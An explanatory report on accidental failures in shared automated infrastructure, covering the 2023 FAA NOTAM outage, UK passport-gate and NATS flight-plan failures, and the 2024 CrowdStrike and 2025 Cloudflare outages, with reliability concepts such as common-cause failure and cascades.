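# Accidental catastrophe from interacting automated systems: how one fault or coincidence spreads through shared infrastructure

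## How one fault can stop a national service

Flight planning, border checks, card payments and electricity supply all run on automated systems, many of which depend on the same few databases, networks and suppliers. In an accidental catastrophe, one fault or coincidence, with no attacker involved, spreads through these shared parts and stops services that have no faults of their own. The failure of the US pilot-notice system on 11 January 2023 is a good first case because the damage was modest and the sequence of events is fairly clear. A mistake in database maintenance halted departures across the United States for nearly two hours.

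### The pilot-notice failure of January 2023

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, issues short warnings to pilots called NOTAMs (Notices to Air Missions, or Notices to Airmen). A notice may report a closed runway, a crane near an airport, a navigation aid out of service or a temporary ban on flying through certain airspace, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) Troubled NOTAM System Has Been on Congress' Radar* (2023). The FAA issues more than 4 million a year, according to the Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Completes Phase One Overhaul* (2026). Pilots cannot legally take off without reviewing NOTAMs, the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ reported.

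Billy Nolen later described the system and the night of the failure to the Senate in *Written Statement Of Billy Nolen, Acting Administrator Federal Aviation Administration*. He wrote that the system had two halves. The older half ran on 30-year-old software and collated the notices from all sources, and the newer half was gradually taking over. The system also had three backup databases, one in Oklahoma City and two in Atlantic City.

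FAA staff first noticed trouble at 3:28 p.m. on 10 January, according to a letter from Nolen to the House of Representatives, reported in AINonline's *FAA Bolsters Safeguards for Notam Maintenance, Database* (2023). (KTVZ gave 8:28 p.m. Eastern time. The five-hour difference probably comes from confusing Eastern time with the universal time used in aviation.) Engineers switched to a backup database, which did not fix the problem, and worked through the night while the FAA kept more than 100 organisations informed over a hotline. Nobody reported any effect on flights. Early in the morning the system seemed to be working again, but formatting faults persisted, and the FAA's air traffic managers ordered a rebuild of the databases.

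The morning rush began before the engineers had finished. At about 7:15 a.m., after consulting the airlines and safety experts, Nolen ordered a ground stop, which halted all departures nationwide. By his own account he lifted it at 9:07 a.m., but the FAA (2023) had announced its end at 8:50 in its running statements, after letting Newark and Atlanta restart early to relieve congestion. Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate hearing, said that more than 1,300 flights were cancelled and more than 9,500 delayed (Cantwell (2023), in *Opening Statement*). Fortune (2023) reported that day that airlines had scheduled more than 21,000 departures.

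On the first evening, the FAA attributed the outage to a damaged database file. Eight days later, it said its preliminary finding was that contract staff had unintentionally deleted files while trying to correct the synchronisation between the live primary database and a backup. In his letter to the House, Nolen added that the attempts to restore the files had also contributed to the outage.

Cantwell asked why the FAA could not simply switch to the backup. Nolen explained that when staff delete outdated notices, the system synchronises the deletion across the primary and the backups. It could not distinguish a mistaken deletion from a routine one. Cantwell concluded that the design lacked "true redundancy", and Nolen agreed.

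### Terms for the parts of an accident

The deletion was the *trigger*, the event that starts an accident. A trigger can be an unusual input, a changed setting or a failed part, and it is often something minor and common, like deleting the wrong file. The damage here came from a *latent defect*, a flaw that does no harm until particular conditions occur. The system immediately copied every change to the backups, which normally kept them current but did harm when the change was wrong.

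The notice system was also a *shared dependency*, meaning a component, supplier or network that many otherwise separate services need. Large airlines drew their notices from an FAA data feed, while smaller operators used a telephone and web service called Flight Service or planning software from outside companies. All of these relied on the same notice system, so they all lost access to up-to-date notices when it failed, and a pilot could not get them by switching from one to another. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the data feed or Flight Service had contributed to the failure.

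A *fallback* is whatever does the work when the automated system stops, whether a second machine or people. The backup databases were the mechanical fallback, and the human one was the telephone, which pilots had used for this purpose before the system moved online. An aviation expert wrote in The Conversation that a pilot flying from Seattle to Miami could in theory call the Miami airport, then call the person responsible for each navigation aid along the route. A few night flights might manage this way, but a morning rush could not, because a fallback with a small fraction of the normal capacity can't serve most users.

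That left Nolen to choose between *failing closed*, which means stopping and letting nothing through, and *failing open*, which means carrying on without the check. Engineers often build one of these responses into a machine, but here Nolen made the decision himself, and he chose to fail closed. Philip Huff, a computer scientist in Little Rock, thought this was the right choice. He told the local station THV11 that the worst case would be to continue operating with the safety systems off.

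### Cascades and common causes

One fault can take out several components in two quite different ways, and a small made-up example shows each.

A website might run on two computers, each of which can answer 100 requests a second and receives 60. If one fails, the load balancer sends its requests to the other, which then receives 120 a second and fails too. This is a *cascade*, a sequence in which each failure makes further failures more likely. The failure spreads here through *load redistribution*, which moves the work of failed components to those still running. Load redistribution is normally a safety feature, but it works only if the remaining components have enough spare capacity. With three computers receiving 60 requests a second each, the loss of one would leave the other two with 90 each, which they could handle without users noticing.

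If the two computers run a program that crashes whenever the date is 29 February, both stop at midnight, though neither caused the other to fail. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause acts on several components and makes them fail together. Adding spare computers with the same program does not help, because they would crash at the same time. Using different components does help, such as a second program written by other people.

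Reliability engineers have formulas for both cascades and common-cause failures, but one question usually distinguishes them: would the second component have survived if it had had far more capacity than it needed? In the website's first failure, it would have. The pilot-notice failure of January 2023 was a common-cause failure, because the backups received the same deletion and extra capacity would not have saved them. People outside engineering use the terms more loosely. The National Archives, which looked into the failure because federal agencies may not destroy records without authority, wrote that the FAA's repairs would guard against a "cascading system failure" (Brewer (2023)). The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because spending on extra capacity to prevent a cascade does not protect against a shared flaw.

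A cascade can also sustain itself. Suppose one computer, which can handle 100 requests a second and usually receives 60, freezes for half a minute. Users get no answer, so their software sends each request again. When the computer recovers, it faces a long queue, much of it from users who have stopped waiting and already sent a new copy. Each answer arrives too late and prompts another request, so the load stays above 100 long after the freeze has ended. Engineers call this a *metastable failure*, an overload that continues after its trigger has gone. Fixing the original fault doesn't end the overload, so somebody has to turn traffic away until the queue clears.

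### Keeping a fault in one place

A *partition* is a boundary inside a system meant to keep a failure on one side. Engineers also call it a bulkhead, after the walls that divide a ship's hull so that one leak does not flood the whole ship. After January 2023, the FAA created a partition by having one of the backup databases copy the primary an hour late. According to Nolen's letter, quoted in Fox Business' *FAA tells lawmakers it made several changes*, the delay is meant to "prevent data errors from immediately reaching that backup database."

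An hour's delay is sensible and easy to add, but it protects the backup only if somebody notices the error and stops the copying within the hour. A subtle error could take longer to notice. The FAA also began to require two people, one of them a federal manager, at any maintenance of the system. This makes an initial error less likely but does not stop one from spreading. Cantwell was not satisfied with either measure. She told Nolen that a different fault could still affect the backup, and she wanted a fully separate system.

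*Staged rollout* applies the idea of a partition to deliberate changes. The operator sends a change to a few machines first, and to the rest only if those stay healthy. Like the hour's delay, this works only if somebody is watching the first machines and the fault appears quickly. A rollout completed in January would not catch a fault that occurs only on 29 February.

The FAA built another fallback, designed for a repeat of May 2021, when extreme weather put the Oklahoma City site out of action. The FAA's *Candidate NOTAM Contingency System Overview* (2023) describes a stopgap in which staff publish new notices on a separate website while pilots read the older ones from the Atlantic City site. This requires an accurate record of the active notices in Atlantic City, so the FAA listed the case where "unreliable data propagates through all databases and services" among the situations the stopgap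 does not cover. More or less the same thing happened in January 2023.

The stopgap has worked since. The main system failed for several hours on 1 February 2025 and again on 22 March, and a group of lawmakers (Klobuchar, Capito and colleagues, 2025) wrote that the FAA had successfully activated the backup. The FAA said in a statement carried by MeriTalk that the February outage had no operational impact. This is evidence that a fallback can prevent a national stoppage, but it is weak evidence about another case of bad data, which the stopgap was never meant to handle. The Department of Transportation moved users off the older half of the system in April 2026 and said in May that it would retire the other half later in the year. The replacement will then be the only authoritative source of notices. It may well be far more reliable, but everyone will still depend on it.

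Sometimes a backup exists but nobody has made sure that it works. In September 2025, the two main airports in Dallas stopped departures for about five hours. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* reported on a letter from American Airlines' chief operating officer. The FAA had told him that two cut fibre-optic cables had affected both the primary and the secondary data paths for radar, radio and computers. The FAA also said that a contractor, L3Harris, had failed to make sure that the redundancies worked properly. An unchecked backup is itself a latent defect, and it is a particular problem because people take risks with the main system when they trust the backup.

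### Why accidents need separate study

In its first hours an accident of this kind looks much like an attack, because a saboteur would also aim to put irregular data into a safety system. On the morning of 11 January 2023 the transportation secretary, Pete Buttigieg, said that the safety messages sent overnight had contained "irregularities", and the White House said that it had no evidence of a cyberattack but was fully investigating (HuffPost). Canada's own notice system failed later the same day, which Cantwell said could not be a coincidence. Nolen replied that the Canadian system had a different architecture and that the two failures were unconnected, but five weeks after the event he still had investigators checking for cyber causes. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) recorded that officials also faced the question of a cyberattack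 on the first evening of the November 2026 ground stop, only the second nationwide one since September 2001.

Accidents and attacks should be treated separately because they call for different defences and different forecasts. An attacker chooses the moment, looks for the weakest part and will disable the fallback too if possible. Accidents aren't aimed, so past failures are a better guide to future ones, and the chance of several unlucky conditions coinciding depends on how likely each one is. Many defences against attackers also don't prevent accidents. The contractors who deleted the FAA's files were working on a system they had been hired to maintain, so no password or firewall would have stopped them. But both kinds of failure can spread in the same way, so a partition helps to contain bad data whether someone introduced it deliberately or by mistake.

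### Three grades of harm

"Catastrophe" covers three grades of harm here. The first, for which the word is strong, is disruption that people later put right. The second is deaths and lasting loss. The third is harm on a national or global scale, such as the long loss of several essential services at once, or a war that begins with a false alarm. The grade depends on how serious the harm is, not how far it spreads. The ground stop of January 2023 covered the whole United States but belongs in the first grade because airlines resumed flying the same morning and the FAA eventually recovered all the deleted files from backup tapes.

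Most documented accidents of this kind are of the first grade, but the pilot-notice system suggests what could move one to a higher grade. The Congressional Research Service attributes a near miss at San Francisco in July 2017 partly to the obscurity of one notice about a closed runway. The crew could have read that notice. If the FAA had failed open in January 2023, letting flights depart while the notice system was down, thousands of crews would have left without any current notices, and some would have been heading for closed runways.

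Nolen could avoid that risk by delaying flights, because an aircraft that has not taken off is safe. A hospital in the middle of an operation and an electricity grid in winter have no comparably safe way to stop. The length of the stoppage also matters. Two hours without departures is a nuisance, but two weeks would begin to interrupt the supply of medicines and spare parts. The outcome would then depend on whether the fallbacks for those supplies needed the same system that had failed.

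## National checks that stopped: passport gates and flight plans in the United Kingdom

Unlike the US notice system in January 2023, British passport control has a fallback that works without the system it replaces. Border officers needed it on the night of 7 May 2024, when a fault in the Home Office's network closed automated passport gates across the country.

### What a passport gate checks

An e-gate compares the traveller's face with the travel document and searches a watchlist for adverse information about the holder. It opens if it finds nothing wrong, and otherwise the traveller has to see an officer. Officers at staffed desks make the same electronic checks. British airports have had gates since 2008 because the gates let large numbers of low-risk passengers through with fewer staff, as David Neal, then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, explained in *An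 inspection of ePassport gates* (2022).

The passport gates failed nationwide three times in under a year. The first failure came at the start of the late May bank holiday weekend in 2023. In a Commons debate reprinted in Streetguide's *Passport e-Gates Network Outage* (2024), Dan Jarvis, speaking for the Labour opposition, blamed it on a failed system upgrade. The second failure came on 25 April 2024, and the third less than two weeks later, on 7 May.

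### The network failure of 7 May 2024

At 7.44 p.m. the Home Office lost network connectivity, and several of its systems stopped, including those for migration and customer services. Lord Sharpe of Epsom, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords this six days later (Parallel Parliament, *Passport e-Gates Network Outage Debate*, 2024). The government's website listed 270 e-gates at 15 air and rail ports (The Independent, *Government told e-gates no longer reliable after latest meltdown causes passenger chaos*). The officers' desks lost their systems as well. Chris Stephens, a Scottish National Party MP, told the Commons that Belfast International had also reported trouble, although it has no e-gates. The gates and the desks depended on the same network, so passengers could not avoid the failure by queuing for an officer instead.

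Officers used laptops that did not rely on the network to check passengers against the Warnings Index, an older watchlist. The technical response began within six minutes and the manual one within an hour. The response kept the border open, but many passengers waited two to three hours, and normal service returned only after midnight. Neal had already described how manual checks caused long queues during the pandemic, even though few people were travelling. Officers had switched the gates off because they had to inspect health forms that the gates could not read.

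Baroness Randerson, a Liberal Democrat, pointed out that the failure began at a quiet time of the day, week and year, on a midweek evening in early May. The same fault on a Saturday morning in August would have sent far more people to the same laptops. The timing also helped at Glasgow, where the repair came just before 12 flights landed, according to a local MP.

The Home Office had chosen to fail closed. Tom Pursglove, the border minister, told the Commons that officers had kept up all security checks and that the delays were necessary to protect the border. In 2026, by contrast, officers running the EU's Entry/Exit System, which records visitors' fingerprints and facial images, suspended the collection of biometrics when the system overwhelmed them. Dropping one part of a check is a limited form of failing open. It is easier to defend when that part can be done later, as fingerprints can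 often be recorded on the visitor's next trip. A watchlist search needs to happen before the visitor leaves the airport, because a wanted person may be hard to find again afterwards.

### How little the Home Office published

Lord Sharpe attributed the outage to a shortage of capacity in a part of the network that controls traffic within the data centres. He said the cumulative effect of Home Office changes to "sustain and modernise" the network had caused the shortage, and that engineers had since added capacity. He ruled out a cyberattack and faults in hardware or software. He said the technical explanation had something to do with a "logical network route", but acknowledged that he had not followed it closely.

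If this account is right, the latent defect built up gradually. Each change may have used a little of the spare capacity without causing harm on its own. A staged rollout protects poorly against this, because every change can pass its own test while the total capacity used approaches the limit. The account omits key details, such as how much capacity was missing and why nobody noticed the margin shrinking. Sharpe said that the various gate failures had different causes, but the public cannot check this.

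Parallel Parliament recorded that the internal review was still under way on 13 May. An MP then asked whether the government would publish a report on the investigation. According to Parallel Parliament's *Immigration Controls* (2024), Pursglove replied on 20 May that, for law enforcement reasons, the government had never commented on operational issues at the border. That is a fair reason to withhold a network diagram, but a weaker one for withholding a general account of a fault that engineers have already repaired.

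The Home Office had been similarly reticent with inspectors, giving Neal only a redacted version of the contract framework for the gates and no details of the standards by which it judged the supplier. He also found that staff kept the manual fault logs poorly, which made patterns hard to identify, although the Home Office said that it had an accurate central record. He repeated the National Audit Office's warning from December 2020 that the border risked disruption if the new watchlist system was unavailable. In *A re inspection of ePassport gates* (2023), Neal complained that the Home Office had not delivered improvements it had accepted two years earlier. These warnings concerned record-keeping and dependence on one system, which would have mattered whichever part failed, although none mentioned the capacity of a data-centre network.

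### One flight plan and two places called DVL

The failure of the UK's flight-planning system on 28 August 2023 is much better documented. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates British aviation, appointed an independent panel, whose findings appear in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). NATS, the company that controls air traffic over the UK, published its own investigation.

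Before a flight through controlled airspace, the airline files a plan that includes the aircraft's type, speed and route. The route lists waypoints, which are named positions with short codes. Most codes have five letters, but some older ones have three, and more than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a code with another. Eurocontrol, the organisation that manages the European air traffic network, converts each plan into a standard format, adds extra waypoints and sends the result to the countries that need it. In the UK, a program at the Swanwick control centre in Hampshire extracts the British part of the route and passes it to a second system, which displays the flight to controllers. This section refers to the program, which NATS calls FPRSA-R, as "the processor".

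At 8.32 a.m. on a bank holiday Monday, the processor received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. The airline had followed the rules, and the plan was valid. The message contained both the airline's original route and Eurocontrol's longer version of it.

The processor first looked for the point where the flight would enter UK airspace, and correctly found a waypoint called APSOV. It then looked for the exit. It took candidates from the longer version and accepted one only if its code also appeared in the original plan. Eurocontrol had added the first two candidates, SITET and ETRAT, so the processor rejected both. The third was Deauville in northern France, whose code is DVL.

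Eurocontrol had added Deauville too, so the processor should have rejected it as the exit point. But the airline's plan also contained the code DVL, where it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The processor matched the codes and accepted the exit, which put the flight's exit from the UK long before its entry.

This raised a *critical exception*, an error after which a program cannot safely continue. The processor disconnected itself from the controllers' system and went into maintenance mode, as it was designed to do, to keep corrupt data from reaching them. A secondary processor took over at once, went through the same steps with the same plan and stopped in the same way. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival.

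The secondary processor had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room. Any of these might have kept the service running after a fire or a broken cable, but both processors ran the same program, so the same fault could stop both. The outage was therefore a common-cause failure, like the mistaken deletion that reached all the FAA's databases.

### Four conditions and a missing check

Duplicate codes were well known in aviation and did not by themselves stop the processor. According to the panel, four conditions had to coincide:

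1. The route had to include two waypoints with the same code, both outside UK airspace, one before the flight entered it and one after it left.
2. One of these waypoints had to be close to the point where the flight left UK airspace.
3. The earlier waypoint had to be in the airline's plan, while the later one appeared only among Eurocontrol's additions.
4. The real exit point had to be missing from the airline's plan.

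NATS listed the same conditions as six by splitting some of them. The conditions are also not fully independent. An airline that names few waypoints around the Channel will probably leave out both the real exit point and Deauville, and so meet the fourth condition and half of the third. Multiplying the four probabilities would therefore make the coincidence seem rarer than it was.

NATS had foreseen this danger in its design guide, which described logic that would have made the processor ignore duplicate waypoints before the flight entered UK airspace. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, acknowledged that it had missed this logic when writing the code. The tests used large volumes of historical and simulated flight plans, but none had the combination needed to reveal the omission.

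In July 2024 NATS supplied a further finding, which the CAA panel added to its review. The original 2018 software also lacked that logic but contained another check, which NATS had not known about. That check would have detected the nonsensical result, sent the plan to a person and let the processor continue with the other plans. Frequentis Comsoft rewrote much of the software in 2021 to support a change in Scottish airspace, and the check was lost without anyone noticing.

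The panel and NATS still disagreed about whether one bad plan should be able to stop the whole processor. NATS argued that stopping and raising an alarm was safest because the software could not tell whether the problem affected one plan or many. Frequentis Comsoft added that no message may go missing, because later messages amend earlier ones and make no sense without them. The panel held that the designers should have provided a way to quarantine a single plan. The panel's view seems better, because the 2018 software could have set the plan aside for a person without losing it or stopping the processor. A limit on quarantined plans could have addressed NATS's concern that the problem might affect many plans, by stopping the processor if, say, ten failed in a row.

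### Six hours to restart

The controllers' system held four hours of flight data, so British airspace did not close at 8.32. But stored data goes out of date as aircraft change their speed, height, route or departure time, and staff now had to enter each change by hand. NATS estimated that it would need to restrict flights after about two hours, however much data it had stored.

Engineers on site restarted the software at 8.59, without success. These first-line engineers each cover 50 to 60 systems, and the specialist was on call at home because of the bank holiday. He helped remotely from 9.06. At 10.12 he and the engineer in charge agreed that he should come in, and he arrived at 11.47, delayed by traffic. He then restarted the hardware, which did not help either.

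No restart could have worked while the plan was still in the queue. A separate message switch delivers plans to the processor and deletes each one only after the processor confirms receipt. The processor had stopped before it could confirm this one, so every time engineers reconnected the two systems, the switch sent the plan again and the processor stopped again. Engineers had created a queue to hold back new messages but did not know that the faulty one was in another queue. This resembles a metastable failure because restarting brings the trouble back, but here the original trigger was still present and no overload was sustaining the failure.

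Colleagues contacted NATS's most senior specialist at 11.53. The specialist did not recognise the fault message and at 12.39 called Frequentis Comsoft, which had built both the switch and the processor and understood how they interacted. At 12.58 the company's engineers told NATS how to isolate the message, although they did not yet know what was wrong with it. Restoring and testing the system took another hour and a half, and automatic processing resumed at 14.27.

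If NATS had called the manufacturer at 9.30 and the later steps had taken as long as they did, the processor would have been running again by about 11.20, more than an hour before the four hours of stored data ran out. This is partly hindsight, since the manufacturer said that NATS's work before the call had helped it to rule out several causes. But the escalation procedure set no time for calling the manufacturer, and staff followed it correctly, one level at a time.

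### What people could do by hand

At a typical busy time the processor handled about 800 plans an hour. Seven terminals at Swanwick allowed manual entry, normally for the few plans that the processor rejected, and staff could enter about 60 an hour between them. If airlines keep filing at the usual rate, the backlog grows by 800 − 60 = 740 plans every hour:

| Hours since the stop | Plans received | Entered by hand | Still waiting |
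|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 60 | 740 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 120 | 1,480 |
| 4 | 3,200 | 240 | 2,960 |
| 6 | 4,800 | 360 | 4,440 |

Clearing the last of these backlogs by hand would have taken 74 hours, even if no more plans had arrived. The problem was also hard to see at first because of the stored data. The processor prepared plans about four hours before controllers needed them, so the plans missing in the first hour were for flights due around midday or later. Some NATS staff misunderstood this and expected restrictions only near the end of the four hours.

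The actual backlog did not match the table, because NATS turned flights away. From 11.00 it limited UK airspace to 360 flights an hour, about three-quarters of the expected demand. It cut the limit to 60 at 12.30 and to 30 at 13.00. The last limit was half the nominal manual rate because staff also had to update the data on airborne flights, which took priority.

Extra staff would have helped only if NATS had added a great many. Each terminal handled between eight and nine plans an hour, so reaching 80 per cent of the normal rate would take about 75 terminals, or 68 more than NATS had. With three shifts a day that means about 200 people, close to NATS's estimate of 200 extra staff for the seven busiest months, at £10.75 million a year. Since the failure cost an estimated £75 million to £100 million, the extra staff would pay for themselves if they prevented nearly all the loss from such a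 failure once every seven to nine years, which is a generous assumption. NATS also argued that so much typing would introduce dangerous errors, and the panel accepted that full manual cover was not justified. The 200 people would probably struggle to stay fast and accurate at a task they might perform once a decade.

Prevention and quicker diagnosis look like better value. A rule about when to call the manufacturer costs almost nothing. NATS estimated that keeping specialist engineers on site at all times would have cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year, but the panel thought summer cover might be worthwhile.

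### Who was harmed, and what stayed safe

The CAA estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours, and at least another 300,000 had shorter delays. The airlines lost about £65 million. The panel could not measure the losses of passengers, airports and insurers accurately, so its total of £75 million to £100 million is a rough estimate.

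NATS lifted the last restriction at 18.03, but the disruption continued for days because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. Alternative flights filled up quickly on a holiday weekend, and Bristol Airport recorded the last effects a week later. Most of the harm was of the lowest grade, but some passengers suffered more. Some could not reach medication packed in their suitcases. One disabled woman was left without the wheelchair she had booked in Portugal, and had not fully recovered several months later.

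NATS's investigators examined radar records, flight data and safety reports from 8.32 until 17.00 and found no flight safety event resulting from the failure. The panel also found no reports of one and praised the staff for keeping aircraft safe. The system failed closed, as its designers intended, and passengers suffered the resulting disruption.

The regulator, the CAA, had given that cost little weight. It chose which new systems to audit mainly by their effect on safety, and it audited neither the processor's introduction in 2018 nor the 2021 rewrite. It could later reasonably cite the absence of safety incidents as evidence that it had judged the safety risk correctly. But a system that always fails safely can still cause costly disruption, and the panel recommended that the CAA also consider how much traffic a system could handle in its fallback mode.

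### What "one in 15 million" means

Both NATS and the manufacturer said that testing could not reasonably have found the fault. NATS noted that the processor had handled more than 15 million flight plans without encountering these circumstances before.

The processor entered service in September 2018, so the 15 million plans represent about five years of work, or 3 million a year. Multiplying the chance per plan by the number of plans gives

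3,000,000 × 1/15,000,000 = 0.2 failures a year,

or one every five years. Both figures describe the same record. The chance per plan might suit an airline wondering about its next flight, but whoever runs the national service needs the rate per year. If the risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one failure in another 15 million plans would be about 63 per cent.

One failure in five years is weak evidence for any rate, because under the usual statistical assumptions it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about once a year to once in 200 years. The July 2024 finding also shortens the period that should count, because before the 2021 rewrite the processor would have passed the troublesome plan to a person. The nationwide stop was therefore possible for only 20 to 32 months before it happened, which makes the observed rate closer to once in two years.

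The 15 million plans also include many that could never have caused trouble, such as those for flights from Manchester to Málaga, which do not pass Devil's Lake. Even the Los Angeles to Paris flight had operated before without incident, because its exact track varied from day to day. The risk came from a small group of long routes with an awkward pair of codes, and tests designed around duplicate codes would have covered that group far better than millions of ordinary plans. NATS was right that it could not test every combination, but it had described this particular danger in its own design guide, which was a good reason to test for it.

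### What NATS changed

NATS first installed filters to catch similar plans before they reached the processor, then corrected the software on the night of 18 September 2023. That probably made an exact repeat almost impossible, but it is still unclear how often some other unforeseen plan might stop both machines. In 2024 the CAA said it would work with NATS to ensure that the processor could keep running after errors nobody had specified. NATS runs about 270 systems, and the flight-plan failure was not the only one to delay flights that year. On 14 June 2023 a local network fault forced staff to coordinate with other control centres by hand, causing 12,395 minutes of delay.

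After a major NATS failure in December 2014, investigators described a serious lack of planning and coordination across the industry for such events. Coordination was still poor in August 2023. NATS held its first conference call with airlines and airports more than three hours after the processor stopped, and several smaller airports and airlines learned of the problem from the news. The telephone system could not handle the number of callers, which a realistic rehearsal would have revealed. NATS has since replaced the system, and the industry planned a joint rehearsal for 2024.

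The larger remedy is to replace both the processor and the ageing system that displays its data to controllers. NATS once planned to introduce the replacement in the 2000s, then in 2015, and by the time of the review the date had slipped to 2030. The panel expected that the staff who understand the old systems would have retired by then. NATS's own investigators wrote that constant upgrades made it "effectively impossible" to keep an up-to-date map of how its systems fit together. They classed this as a minor finding, but the panel called it major, with good reason, since engineers had spent four hours restarting a processor while the cause was in a neighbouring system's queue.

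## One faulty file sent to every machine: CrowdStrike in 2024 and Cloudflare in 2025

The flight plan that disrupted British air traffic in August 2023 stopped two computers because both ran the same program. On 19 July 2024, a faulty file from CrowdStrike, an American security company, stopped about 8.5 million computers. In November 2025, Cloudflare, which delivers web pages and protects websites from attacks, sent a faulty file across its own network, and many of its customers' sites stopped loading. Both companies released new versions of their programs in stages, but they sent the files those programs read to every machine at once.

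### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of intrusion. It receives two kinds of update, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). New versions of the program go first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends small files that describe suspicious behaviour for the program to look for. In July 2024 CrowdStrike did not release these files in stages, and customers had much less control over them.

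Version 7.11, released in February 2024, could monitor named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data and attackers sometimes abuse. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to this feature. The feature's definition listed 21 fields on which a file could set conditions, but the program supplied values for only 20. If a file set a real condition on the last field, the program would look for a value that did not exist.

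The mismatch went undetected through 12 automated test cases, a stress test in March and four live releases between March and April. In all of them, the 21st field contained a wildcard, a condition that matches anything, so the program never needed the missing value. Because the tests and releases all shared this gap, each success added little evidence about the 21st field. CrowdStrike nevertheless gave the earlier successes as one reason it had trusted the July file.

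One of the two sets of conditions in that file required a specific value in the 21st field. A separate program, the validator, checked the file against the definition, which listed 21 fields, and passed it. CrowdStrike sent it out at 4.09 a.m. UTC. The next time Windows reported activity on a named pipe, the sensor looked for the 21st item in a list of 20 and picked up whatever lay beyond the end. The code checked for an empty entry, but this leftover data was not empty, so the sensor treated it as a memory address. The address was invalid, and the computer crashed when the sensor tried to read from it.

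### Why the computers stayed down

When an ordinary program makes an error like this, it closes and the user can reopen it. But part of Falcon runs inside the kernel, the core of Windows, which controls memory and hardware for everything else. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that kernel code cannot fail and restart on its own. Windows stops the whole computer instead, because continuing with a damaged kernel could corrupt the user's data.

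Security companies accept this risk because a program running in the kernel can observe the whole system and start early enough to catch malware that loads before ordinary programs do. It is also harder for an intruder with administrator rights to switch off.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 5.27, after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had been switched off or disconnected until then. Computers that had already downloaded the file kept it on disk. When they restarted, Falcon loaded early, read the same file and crashed them again, usually before they could download a replacement. NATS's engineers had the same trouble with the flight plan that kept returning from a queue, but they had only one queue to clear. CrowdStrike's customers had to repair each computer by hand unless their administrators could automate the work, as TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were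 affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reported.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the faulty update affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1 per cent of the total. Microsoft later counted fewer crash reports than this, but only some customers send them, so the lower count does not show that the estimate was too high. The percentage understates the harm because many of CrowdStrike's customers run essential services, such as hospitals.

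CrowdStrike measured the recovery by how many of its Windows sensors were online compared with the week before. Its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) gives more than 97 per cent for 24 July and about 99 per cent for 29 July. These figures include the computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers back in use must have been lower.

### The file that outgrew its limit

Cloudflare's machines sit between websites and their visitors. One of their jobs is to tell people from bots, the automated programs that copy pages or try stolen passwords. A machine-learning model scores every request using a list of traits called features. Cloudflare regenerates the file containing this list every five minutes and sends it to the whole network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bot.

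The failure on 18 November 2025 began with a change to a database's permissions, according to *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, by Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025). At 11.05 UTC, as part of an effort to make the database safer, engineers let users see the details of some underlying tables that they could already use indirectly. The query that produced the feature file retrieved every column in a table of a given name without specifying the database. After the change, it matched the table in two places and returned duplicates.

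The software that read the file reserved memory for at most 200 features, for the sake of speed. Cloudflare was using about 60, which seemed a comfortable margin. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software had no instruction for handling that error except to stop. (Prince wrote that the file had doubled in size, but twice 60 is only 120. He also wrote that it held more than 200 features, and he did not reconcile the figures.)

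Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of this software to a new one. The new version crashed on the faulty file, and visitors saw error pages. The old version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marked it as coming from a bot. Websites that blocked bots therefore turned away real visitors, while those that didn't use the score were unaffected. Having two versions limited the damage, although Cloudflare had not kept both for that purpose.

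### Why it looked like an attack

For a while the network kept failing and recovering. Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. The network received a new file every five minutes, sometimes good and sometimes bad, until the whole cluster was updated and every file was bad.

The permission change was thus rolled out in stages, which limited how much of the database had the new permissions. But a single updated part could still produce a faulty file for the entire network. The staged rollout also made the fault harder to diagnose. Engineers thought that someone might be flooding the network with traffic, as attackers had done recently. Cloudflare's public status page then went down too, although it ran on another company's equipment, and some of the team suspected that an attacker was targeting both. Prince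 called the status page outage a coincidence.

An automated test triggered an alert at 11.31, but the engineers first investigated a data-storage service that had failed only because it depended on the crashed software. By 13.37 they were confident that the feature file was the cause. At 14.24 they stopped the system from producing new files, and at 14.30 they sent out an old one, which restored most traffic. Cloudflare later said the outage lasted about two hours and ten minutes, but by Prince's times it lasted about three hours.

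Many customers could not log in to change their settings during the outage because the login page used a Cloudflare bot check that was also down. When customers returned, the backlog of attempts and retries overloaded the control panel from 14.40 until about 15.30, when engineers gave it more capacity. This resembled a metastable failure because the overload began after the original fault had gone.

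### Twenty-five minutes in December

The second failure came on 5 December 2025, while Cloudflare was protecting customers from a serious flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. To inspect more of each incoming request, its engineers began a staged rollout that enlarged a memory buffer from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, and they turned the tool off because they did not need it at the time.

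They turned it off through a system that sends settings to the whole network within seconds. The setting was a kill switch, meant for disabling a faulty rule quickly, and nobody had ever applied it to this type of rule (Cloudflare, 2025). The older software skipped the rule, then looked for the results the rule would have produced and failed when it found none. The error had been in the code for years. The new version of the software was unaffected this time.

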